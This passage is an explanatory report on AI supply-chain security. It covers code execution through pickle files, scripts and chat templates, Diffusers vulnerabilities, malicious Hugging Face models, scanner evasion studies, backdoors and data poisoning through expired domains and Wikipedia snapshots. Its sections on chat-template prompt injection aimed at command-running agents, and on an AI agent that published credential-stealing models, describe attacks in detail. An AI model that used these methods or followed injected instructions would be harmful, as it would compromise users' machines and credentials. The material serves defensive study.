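# AI supply-chain security: third-party models, datasets and tenant isolation in the cloud

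## What is the AI supply chain, and what do cloud customers share?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not build all of it themselves. They take a model from one party, training data from another and software libraries from hundreds more, and run the result on a cloud provider's machines. The AI supply chain is all of these outside parts and the people and companies that make, store and deliver them. An artefact is any file or package that an organisation takes from outside and uses in an AI system, such as a model, a dataset or a container image (a packaged program). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines the chain more narrowly, as the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves artefacts. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also counts hardware and outside services.

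To measure the size of the AI supply chain, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Those projects directly depend on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those need in turn, the researchers counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. A typical firm would choose fewer projects, since the reference system covers every role, but its cloud provider probably runs many of the others on its behalf.

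A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text the model produces for a given input text. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. Inference is the use of the trained model on a new input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

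### An insurer builds a claims agent

Suppose an insurer wants software to read incoming claims, compare each with the customer's policy and draft a decision. The steps the insurer takes are ordinary.

The supply chain begins at a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face, the dominant hub, hosts over two million models and 1.5 million datasets. The insurer downloads an open-weight model from there. It did not make the weights, the tokeniser (a file that governs how text becomes the units a model processes) or the library that loads them both. So it has to trust the publisher, the hub and the library's developers, whose default settings determine what happens when the file opens. Pickle, a Python format long used for weights, can run code when a program loads it, whereas Safetensors stores only numbers and their description, so reading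 it runs no code.

Many models on a hub are modified versions of earlier ones, so the insurer also has to trust the people behind those earlier versions, and often it cannot find out who they are. For their licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) took the Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" in August 2025 and added their declared ancestors, which gave 152,246 models. They could connect only 39,942 of these, about a quarter, to any identifiable training dataset.

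A model's security problems can pass to the models built from it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them named in code on GitHub, the main public site for sharing source code. One was a small classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, flagged because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub projects. Other people had built 24 models from it, only four of which had moved to safetensors. A name in a code file does not prove that anyone loaded the model, so these counts measure exposure rather than harm. The flagged model with the most mentions was a test file of Hugging Face's own.

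Next the insurer fine-tunes the model, that is, continues training it on a smaller dataset suited to the task. It finds a public collection of labelled claims and uses it to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original model. The adapter works properly only with the exact model version it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency tool records or enforces this pairing.

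The insurer wrote neither the examples nor the labels, so it trusts whoever gathered the claims, labelled them and ran the sites the text came from. Any of these people could commit data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Even an honest collector can pass on material that nobody checked. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion items behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. There was no provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who made an artefact, from what, and whether it has changed since. The insurer knows which claims it used itself, but it may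 know nothing about the data behind the original model.

Finally the insurer deploys the model on a managed cloud platform, where the provider supplies the machines and keeps the model running. The insurer's developers connect the model to the claims database, the document store and the payment system. This makes it an AI agent, a language model with tools and credentials that let it take actions as well as write text. The insurer wrote the agent's instructions and some connecting code. Others built the platform, the hardware and most of the libraries, and any of these can fail in ways that predate AI. Early in 2026, for example, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and the release stole cloud credentials from those who installed it.

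The agent also reads text from claimants, whom the insurer has no reason to trust. A claimant could try prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a claim form could contain a hidden instruction to approve payment.

### What the insurer shares with other customers

The insurer is a tenant of the cloud provider, meaning a customer of a service whose infrastructure also serves other customers. Tenant isolation is the technical separation that stops one tenant from reading or changing another's data or workloads. The degree of separation depends on what the tenants share.

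Many platforms run customers' programs in containers. A container is a packaged program that runs apart from others but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines, and its documentation page *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the shared kernel can break out of a container and reach the host and everything else running there. A microVM is a small virtual machine used to isolate workloads more strongly than a container does. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* assumes that tenants who can set up their own workspaces run untrusted code, and recommends strict network rules and a microVM or similar sandbox for them.

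The provider's management systems, called the control plane, create machines, start jobs and set permissions. Customers' programs run in the data plane. A breach of the control plane tends to be worse, because a tenant who can change another tenant's settings there can switch off all the other protections. AI platforms mix the two planes to an unusual degree. The insurer's model may well run in an account that the provider owns and the insurer cannot see, according to *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, an online course in testing cloud security. The model may also run under an identity that the provider supplied, with permission to call the control plane.

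A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person, and it carries permissions. To use it, the program obtains an access token, a temporary credential that lets whoever holds it act as that identity. A token can also contain OAuth scopes, which limit the kinds of service it can be used with.

On a typical cloud machine, the token comes from the metadata service, an address inside the machine that gives its software configuration details and access tokens. When the claims agent wants a policy document, its code requests a token from this address and presents it to the storage service, which returns the file. Google Cloud documents the same sequence for its storage. This saves developers from writing a password into the program, but the metadata service does not distinguish between programs on the machine. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query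 the address can access all the values there, and tells customers to take care when running third-party processes. Code inside a downloaded model file is one such process.

Google Cloud creates some of these identities itself. It creates default service accounts automatically when a customer enables certain services, and the customer is responsible for managing them. It also creates and manages service agents, which some of its services use to access a customer's resources and act on the customer's behalf. The insurer's system can therefore contain an identity with wide permissions that nobody at the firm decided on. Such permissions conflict with least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task requires. They also help an attacker with lateral movement, which is using access gained on one system to reach others.

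### How this differs from ordinary software

An engineer at the insurer can open a Python library and read what it does. If she opens a model's weights, she sees numbers and cannot read off a rule such as "reject late claims". Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and container images, whose behaviour a person can work out from their contents, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. Hardly anyone reads 11,508 packages, but someone who becomes suspicious of a library can check its code.

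She also cannot rebuild the model to check it. With some ordinary software, an outsider can compile the published source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the file on offer; a difference reveals tampering. Training does not repeat exactly, because graphics processors finish their operations in varying order, which changes how results are rounded, and the tiny differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure give different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch is not evidence of it. Faults in a model are also harder to notice. The wrong version of a library often crashes a program, whereas a model with altered weights keeps producing plausible text.

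The other difference is that an AI platform runs customers' code as its normal business. A training job is a program that the customer wrote, and a pickle model can be one too. An attacker who targets a hosted payroll service, by contrast, must usually find a bug before the service will run his code. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* makes this its central point, and adds that the provider's logs will show an attack through customer code as a training job that ran. Running customers' code is not new in itself, since cloud companies have long rented out machines for that purpose. But on an AI platform the customer's program runs inside the provider's own environment, often under the provider's identity, so safety depends on what the code can reach once it has started.

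### Three kinds of failure

An artefact can run code. When someone at the insurer loads a pickle model, a program hidden in the file starts with the loading machine's permissions. It can do harm within seconds, before the model has produced any output. Nguyen and colleagues also count models whose unsafe operations begin later, during inference. These belong in the same category because the attack still works by executing a program.

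An artefact can carry hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the input to a model contains a chosen trigger. For example, the claims agent might judge thousands of claims soundly but approve any claim that contains one odd phrase. Safetensors does not prevent this, because the file stores only numbers and the backdoor is encoded in them.

A running system can also reach data that it should not, even if no artefact is malicious. The insurer's model may be exactly what its publisher claimed, but the service account it uses may be able to open personnel files as well as claims. A prompt injection or a mistake by the agent could then lead it to open the personnel files.

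Attackers can chain these failures. For example, code in a model file may fetch a token from the metadata service and use it to copy a database. It is still useful to distinguish the failures because they need different defenses. A safer file format addresses only code execution, and narrower permissions do not correct a backdoored model's decisions on claims.

### Another customer's data, or too much of one's own

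When a running system reaches data it should not, who can fix the problem depends largely on whose data it is. In cross-tenant access, one customer reaches another customer's data or workloads. The victim may have configured everything correctly, and generally only the provider can repair the fault. In excessive access within one tenant, a program can reach more of its own organisation's data than its task requires. The customer can often correct this itself if it knows which permissions exist.

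*Attacking Cloud Service Providers* illustrates the difference with managed notebooks, web pages in which a customer writes and runs code. In two cases, at Amazon and Google, an attack on a notebook gave the attacker the notebook's own permissions and stayed inside the account that owned it. In Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, researchers at the security firm Orca found that the notebook servers did not check identity at all, so anyone who had a notebook's identifier could read and overwrite it, even if it belonged to someone else. Microsoft fixed the flaw in two days.

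Reports often blur whose data an attack exposes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and showed how much its default permissions allowed it to take. TechRadar reported in its headline that the flaw "exposes customer data", which readers could easily take to mean the data of Google's customers in general. The exposed customer data was in the storage of the customer who had deployed the agent. The agent also got into Google's own restricted repositories, which is a breach of the provider but not of another tenant.

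Specialists also misclassify attacks. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* lists an earlier Unit 42 study of Vertex AI under cross-tenant theft, yet the caption to its diagram describes a poisoned model spreading across a single customer's platform. Kubernetes uses "tenant" for both a separate customer and a team within one company, so a "cross-tenant" flaw may let one department read another's files. The safest way to classify an attack is to check whose account the attacker started in and whose data they ended up with.

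An identity with excessive permissions can also allow cross-tenant access when it serves many customers. Researchers from the security firm Wiz ran a legitimate training job on SAP AI Core, the business-software company SAP's platform for running AI models, and went on to gain administrator rights over the shared cluster. Those rights gave them access to other customers' cloud credentials.

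## How can loading a downloaded model run an attacker's code?

To load a model, a program turns a file on disk into objects in its own memory. For some formats the program just copies numbers, but for others it carries out instructions written by whoever made the file. The command to load the model is much the same in both cases, so an engineer may not know which kind of file she has. An attacker can put instructions in a pickle file, in a Python script stored beside the weights, or in the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation's text before the model reads it.

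### How pickle rebuilds a model

Pickle can save almost any Python object, including a trained model with its weights, layers, settings and references to library code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this interpreter the Pickle Machine.

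The interpreter keeps a stack, a pile of objects that instructions take values from and add results to. Most instructions do something harmless, such as creating a number or a list. But one kind imports a function by name from any Python library on the machine and puts it on the stack. Another kind takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the instructions end, the interpreter returns the top object to the program as the loaded model.

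Legitimate model files use these instructions too. A library's developers can define a function that rebuilds a class of object, for example by reading weights from a file. When someone saves such an object, pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and the interpreter calls the function when it loads the file. But the interpreter does not check that the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The command then runs with the permissions of the program that loaded the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing. An attacker can also replace one of the model's own methods, so that the malicious code runs only when someone uses the model.

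Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, nevertheless adopted pickle in 2018. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) credits that decision with making pickle the industry standard. The security company JFrog described an early case in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Malicious pickle models found on Hugging Face since then have stolen credentials and let their makers run commands remotely on the machines that loaded them.

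Pickle is becoming less common among new models, but many older ones still use it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered no other format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

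### Python scripts in the repository

Some models use an architecture that the standard libraries do not include. Their publishers put Python files that define it in the model's repository and name those files in its configuration file, and the loading library imports them. Importing a Python file runs it, so an attacker can run code this way without using a pickle file.

Hugging Face's libraries have a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. While it is off, the library stops with an error if a repository requires its own code. The error message points to the code and explains how to switch the setting on. The protection depends on the user reading the code first and being able to recognise an attack in it.

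Attackers can also ask the victim to run malicious code. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake repository that had malware in a script, rather than in the weights, and instructions telling users to run it. Datasets can carry scripts as well. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code through a remote-code loader and a template in its configuration.

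### The Diffusers flaws

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects a user only if the library enforces the setting. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has roughly seven million downloads a month. In July 2026, *FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, disclosed three vulnerabilities in Diffusers that let a repository run its own code without the user's permission.

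Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. In the download stage, it fetched the configuration, checked whether the repository called for custom code, and stopped if the user had not allowed such code. Otherwise, it fetched the remaining files. In the loading stage, it read the configuration again from disk, worked out which Python file to import, and imported it without checking the user's permission.

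- **CVE-2026-44827** (severity 8.8 out of 10) arose because the two stages recognised custom code by different rules. The check overlooked a file with one particular name, but the loader imported it, even if the configuration never mentioned it. An attacker could build the file around a genuine pipeline so that the model still worked.
- **CVE-2026-45804** (7.5) depended on timing. The library requested the configuration and the other files separately, and took the newest version each time. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could add code after the check. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, so he could not aim at a particular victim. But he could change and restore a popular repository again and again and catch some of the people downloading it for the first time.
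- **CVE-2026-44513** (8.8) covers three variants reported by a GitHub user called Vancir. In one, the user took a model from one repository and its pipeline code from another, and the library checked the wrong repository's files. In the others, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the download stage never ran and neither did the check.

Zaban and Shani trace all of these to a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action it protects. This fits the 0.3-second race, but the other attacks work on a repository that never changes. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the variants it covers to a more general cause, the placement of the check in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. Pinning a model, which means requesting one fixed version of it, closes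 the race because both requests then return the same version, but it does not help against a malicious file already in that version.

Zafran reported its findings on 19 March, and at the end of April Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, which checks permission when it imports code. For users who could not update, The Hacker News relayed the maintainers' advice to search local model folders for unexpected Python files before loading them. As of 27 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no evidence that anyone had exploited the race.

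Zafran also found a related problem in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. Even after a user had read and approved a repository's code, the library could in some cases fetch a newer version that the user had not reviewed and run it with only a warning.

### Chat templates

GGUF is a file format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and metadata, including a chat template written in Jinja, a language for generating text. Each time the user sends a message, the program running the model uses the template to combine its instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into a single text. A template can contain conditions, so it can treat some messages differently from others.

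A malicious chat template can try to break out of Jinja and reach Python functions that execute commands. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that blocks this, but servers that use plain Jinja lack this protection. A sandbox does not stop a template from adding text to the conversation that the user never sees, because adding text is what templates are for. This hidden text amounts to a prompt injection that arrives with the model.

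### Two campaigns in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, a researcher using the name Root0ne published the results of a scan of Hugging Face through a project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site the day before, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total.

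Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each GGUF file had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. Software such as llama.cpp and Ollama never reads that part of the file, so the program did nothing by itself and did not affect the model's answers. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that each model began every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it unpacked and started the hidden program. Antivirus software and pickle scanners had flagged neither file in the researcher's tests.

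The other three were copies of one small model, which an account called timdedid advertised to security specialists. When a message contained an ordinary phrase such as "What is", the template inserted false system instructions. These were aimed at AI agents that can run commands, because such an agent might download and run a script without asking anyone. Malspark could not recover that script, so its purpose is unknown.

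Loading the file was not enough to run the attacker's code in either case, because someone or something had to act on the model's output. The number of victims is unclear. Download counts can overstate it, since one person or automated system can download a file many times. But the count also leaves out a copy of a timdedid model that was still available in Ollama's own library after Hugging Face had disabled all five.

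JFrog found the other campaign on 24 November. Someone was directing an agent built on ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing tool. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the tool appeared in July 2026 and that attackers soon adopted it. The agent published what looked like a tuned Llama model, but the files held a credential-stealing program and no usable weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays JFrog's findings, reports that the agent put its attack in the repository's custom Python code, in two pickle files and in the chat template. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off blocks the Python code. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and a sandbox blocks the attack in the template.

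The program collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, along with any Kubernetes service-account token, and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The theft is hard to spot because a server that loads models is expected to contact Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it. The program ran first on the agent's own machine, where a test had exposed the agent's API key and database password by fourteen seconds after publication.

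Five hours later the same account published a repository that contained no weights. Hugging Face's scanner gave no warning, and the repository had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. The account created 13 repositories in total, nine of them malformed to probe how a library loads tokenisers. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### What the Malspark scan could not detect

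None of the 13 ARTEX repositories would have appeared in Malspark's scan, because Hugging Face had removed them two days earlier. A scan of one day's repositories misses anything that attackers have already withdrawn or not yet published, and attackers can time their uploads accordingly. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog saw a rush of new pages on 29 and 30 November, part of a campaign that used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (hosted demonstrations) and at least 201 model repositories to lead visitors to malware on other sites. Some of the model repositories were empty, so scanning their files would have found nothing.

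The scan also seems to have covered only a few kinds of attack. The researcher's free tool, gguf-radar, examines the chat template and the data after the weights in a GGUF file. If the scan relied on the same two checks, it could not have found a malicious pickle file, a harmful Python script or a backdoor in the weights. Those checks would also have had little to examine in most of the 3.27 million repositories, which contain no GGUF file. The five malicious repositories are about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 GGUF repositories. The rate for the whole site, one in 655,000, is a poor estimate of how rare malicious models are.

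### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem with pickle by leaving out most of what pickle can do. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the library that opens a safetensors file must already contain the model's code. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure.

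Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain a Python script or a malicious chat template, and the weights can still encode a backdoor. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the weights, and a program that opens that copy gets no protection from the safetensors one. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both had 1.7 billion downloads a month. People who adapt a model often add their own pickle files. The researchers found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings.

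Converting old models is also risky, because the converter has to load the pickle file. Hugging Face has an automated service that converts models and proposes the safetensors version to their owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer, a security company, built a malicious PyTorch model that let its researchers impersonate this service. They could then have proposed altered files to any project that trusted the service.

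### Restricting what a pickle file can call

A user who needs a pickle model can load it with an interpreter that permits only functions on an allowlist. PyTorch includes one, the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6.

PyTorch's safe unpickler accepts only listed types of object. The list suits models that PyTorch itself produces, but many libraries add their own types. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the unpickler would refuse. Some libraries, including the text-analysis library Flair and NVIDIA's NeMo, respond by switching the protection off in their own loading functions. An engineer who uses one of these libraries may therefore lose PyTorch's safe default without changing any setting.

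PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the type of model the user expects to load and reads the library's source code to find what such a model can contain. It keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall allows pickle files to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it allows files to import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. It examines each class once and stops when the queue is empty.

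PickleBall produces one list of things a model file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. When a program loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's usual pickle interpreter and blocks any call that is not on the list. It swaps a forbidden import for an empty stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Flair models often contain leftover training records that the lists do not cover, but most of those records are never used, so PickleBall could load 17 of 18 Flair models, while the weights-only unpickler could load none.

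In tests on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%). The weights-only unpickler loaded 62.3% of the benign models. Creating a PickleBall policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added less than half a millisecond to the median load time.

The failures were concentrated in a few libraries. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, and many of the failures came from inconsistent names in the code. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might in theory combine permitted functions to do harm, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. Other scanners had already caught 82 of the 84 malicious models, so the perfect score does not show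 how PickleBall would handle a new attack.

### How scanners judge a model

A restricted loader acts while a model is loading. A scanner examines the file beforehand and issues a warning. Most scanners compare the functions named in the file with a list.

ModelScan uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. The list is incomplete because many ordinary-looking functions in Python's libraries call dangerous ones internally, and nobody has listed them all. Fickling uses an allowlist and warns about everything else, including much of what harmless models need. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two lists and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither. Liu and colleagues compare the effect to crying wolf, because people see so many warnings about harmless models that they stop reading them. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors it for suspicious requests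 to the operating system, so it has to run the attacker's code to detect it.

Scanners must find pickle data before they can check it, and frameworks often store it inside archives or compressed files. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five common frameworks load pickle data. All four scanners tested, including the two services that then ran on Hugging Face, missed the attack completely on 19 of these routes. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked against all four scanners. Of 133 functions they collected from Python and popular libraries that could help an attack, the best scanner missed 89% and the others missed nearly all.

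Specialists designed these attacks to get past scanners, so the figures do not describe everyday malware. But they show that a clean result means little against a skilled attacker. In response, Protect AI updated its scanner, which had done best, and the developers of the Keras framework closed one route of attack. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but postponed fixing another, saying it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". About a year later, Qin and colleagues tried seven of the published examples on the latest versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling. None of the scanners could complete a scan of any example. A failed scan has the same effect as a clean result if a company's system lets through anything that has no warning attached.

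### What the tests measured

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) attacked the lists themselves. They made 3,000 malicious models using three methods and ran each through five tools. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. The most effective method replaces a library function that scanners treat as safe with a harmful one of the same name. It escaped detection in 63% of its tests, including 961 of the 1,000 against PyTorch's weights-only unpickler.

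That method works only if the victim first installs a software package from the attacker, which is a demanding condition. The attacker's code is then already on the machine, and loading the model only triggers it. The researchers argue that the condition is realistic because many model pages tell users to install extra packages. Their other two methods work only if the user disables the weights-only unpickler.

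Qin and colleagues designed a scanner, DITTO, to reduce both kinds of error. It uses the framework's own loading code to find the pickle data, so it does not need a separate method for each kind of archive. It then steps through the instructions, skipping the risky ones but recording what each would have done. A language model reads the relevant part of this record and judges whether the behaviour looks like ordinary rebuilding or an attack. The context can settle cases that a list cannot. For example, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged a harmless YOLO model because it used a general-purpose function for looking up attributes, whereas DITTO identified that the function was only fetching part of the model.

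The table gives the error rates from the three studies that tested both malicious and benign models. A model that a restricted loader wrongly refuses counts as a false alarm.

| Study and test set | Tool | Malicious models missed | False alarms on benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 benign | ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| | ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% |
| | Weights-only unpickler | 0% | 37.7% |
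| | PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% |
| Pradhan and colleagues: 3,000 malicious, 3,000 benign | PickleScan | 100% | 0% |
| | ModelScan | 100% | 0% |
| | Fickling | 0% | 94.5% |
| | Weights-only unpickler | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| | ModelTracer | 10.6% | 0% |
| Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 benign | ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% |

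The same tool can perform very differently from one study to another. The weights-only unpickler refused 37.7% of benign models in a test by Kellas and colleagues, who deliberately chose libraries with their own object types, but 1.8% in a test by Pradhan and colleagues, who used the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face. ModelTracer missed nearly half the malicious models in the first study because it does not flag file reads or writes. It did much better against ShadowPickle, probably because many of those attacks started programs or opened network connections, which it does flag. A company choosing a scanner learns more from a test set that resembles its own models than from an average across studies.

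Failed scans also make some error rates look lower than they should. Qin and colleagues calculated each tool's error rates using only the models it managed to scan, which for ModelScan was 79.3% of them. ModelScan missed seven of the roughly 83 malicious models it scanned. Counting the nine or so malicious models it could not scan as misses would roughly double its miss rate, to 17%.

DITTO has the best results in the table, but they depend on which language model makes the final judgement. The default was a version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that print a message instead of doing damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. An attacker can also put text in a model file to influence the language model's judgement. DITTO still caught the attack in a preliminary test of this, but one test is weak evidence that it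 would withstand an attacker who keeps trying different wordings. DITTO also takes about four seconds per model, while the older scanners take a fraction of a second.

### Why rare attacks make scanning hard

When malicious models are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public repositories include exactly five malicious ones, as Malspark found, and that a scanner catches all five. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless repositories, a better rate than DITTO's. It would then raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 656 would be genuine.

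The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of repositories that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *d* is already 1, so only a lower *f* can raise the share of alarms that are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 1.5 harmless repositories in every million. In 2025 JFrog claimed that its own scanner had cut false alarms by 96%. That would reduce the 3,270 false alarms to about 130, which is few enough to review but still 26 for every real one.

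The result is sensitive to *p*, and five is probably too low because of what Malspark's scan could not detect. With 500 malicious repositories, about 13% of the alarms would be genuine. Still, Hugging Face's actual warnings suggest that false alarms are a real problem. In Qin and colleagues' sample of 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless.

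The insurer has an easier job than the hub. If its engineers load 50 new models a year, a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about one false alarm every 20 years. At PickleScan's measured rate of 28.7%, they would investigate about 14 a year if all the models used pickle. They can avoid most of that work by choosing safetensors versions that need no custom code, which leaves time to read the scripts and chat templates of the remaining models.

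## Can a dataset or a set of weights carry hidden behaviour?

A model learns its behaviour from training examples, so someone who controls a few of those examples can control what the model does in a few situations. Researchers have repeatedly built models that work normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. These backdoors are in the weights, so pickle scanners and safetensors don't protect against them.

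An outsider can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to data that somebody else will train on. A publisher can also train a backdoor into a model or adapter before uploading it.

### Buying a dataset's expired domains

Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of including the images, because storing the images would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the listed sites, sometimes years after its makers compiled the list. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired and are for sale. Whoever buys one can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

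Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have used this method to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

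The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, so the researchers tested whether changing the images was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images from domains on sale for $1,000 in total, then trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misidentify a chosen picture. They also bought some expired domains and logged visitors for six months, counting more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, although they served only error pages.

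### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers who train models on Wikipedia generally use the complete snapshots it publishes on a schedule. At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

The software took nearly a day to work through the articles, in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually use earlier snapshots to predict an article's turn to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour. They combined these findings to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates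 ignore Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts. The researchers expected these defences to keep a real attacker well below the estimates.

After hearing from the researchers, the publishers of six image datasets, including LAION-400M, added a hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes. The check also rejects images that websites have only resized or re-saved, which happens often. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. By the time the researchers updated their paper in 2024, three newer datasets had appeared without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include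 volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

### Poisoned comments on ordinary websites

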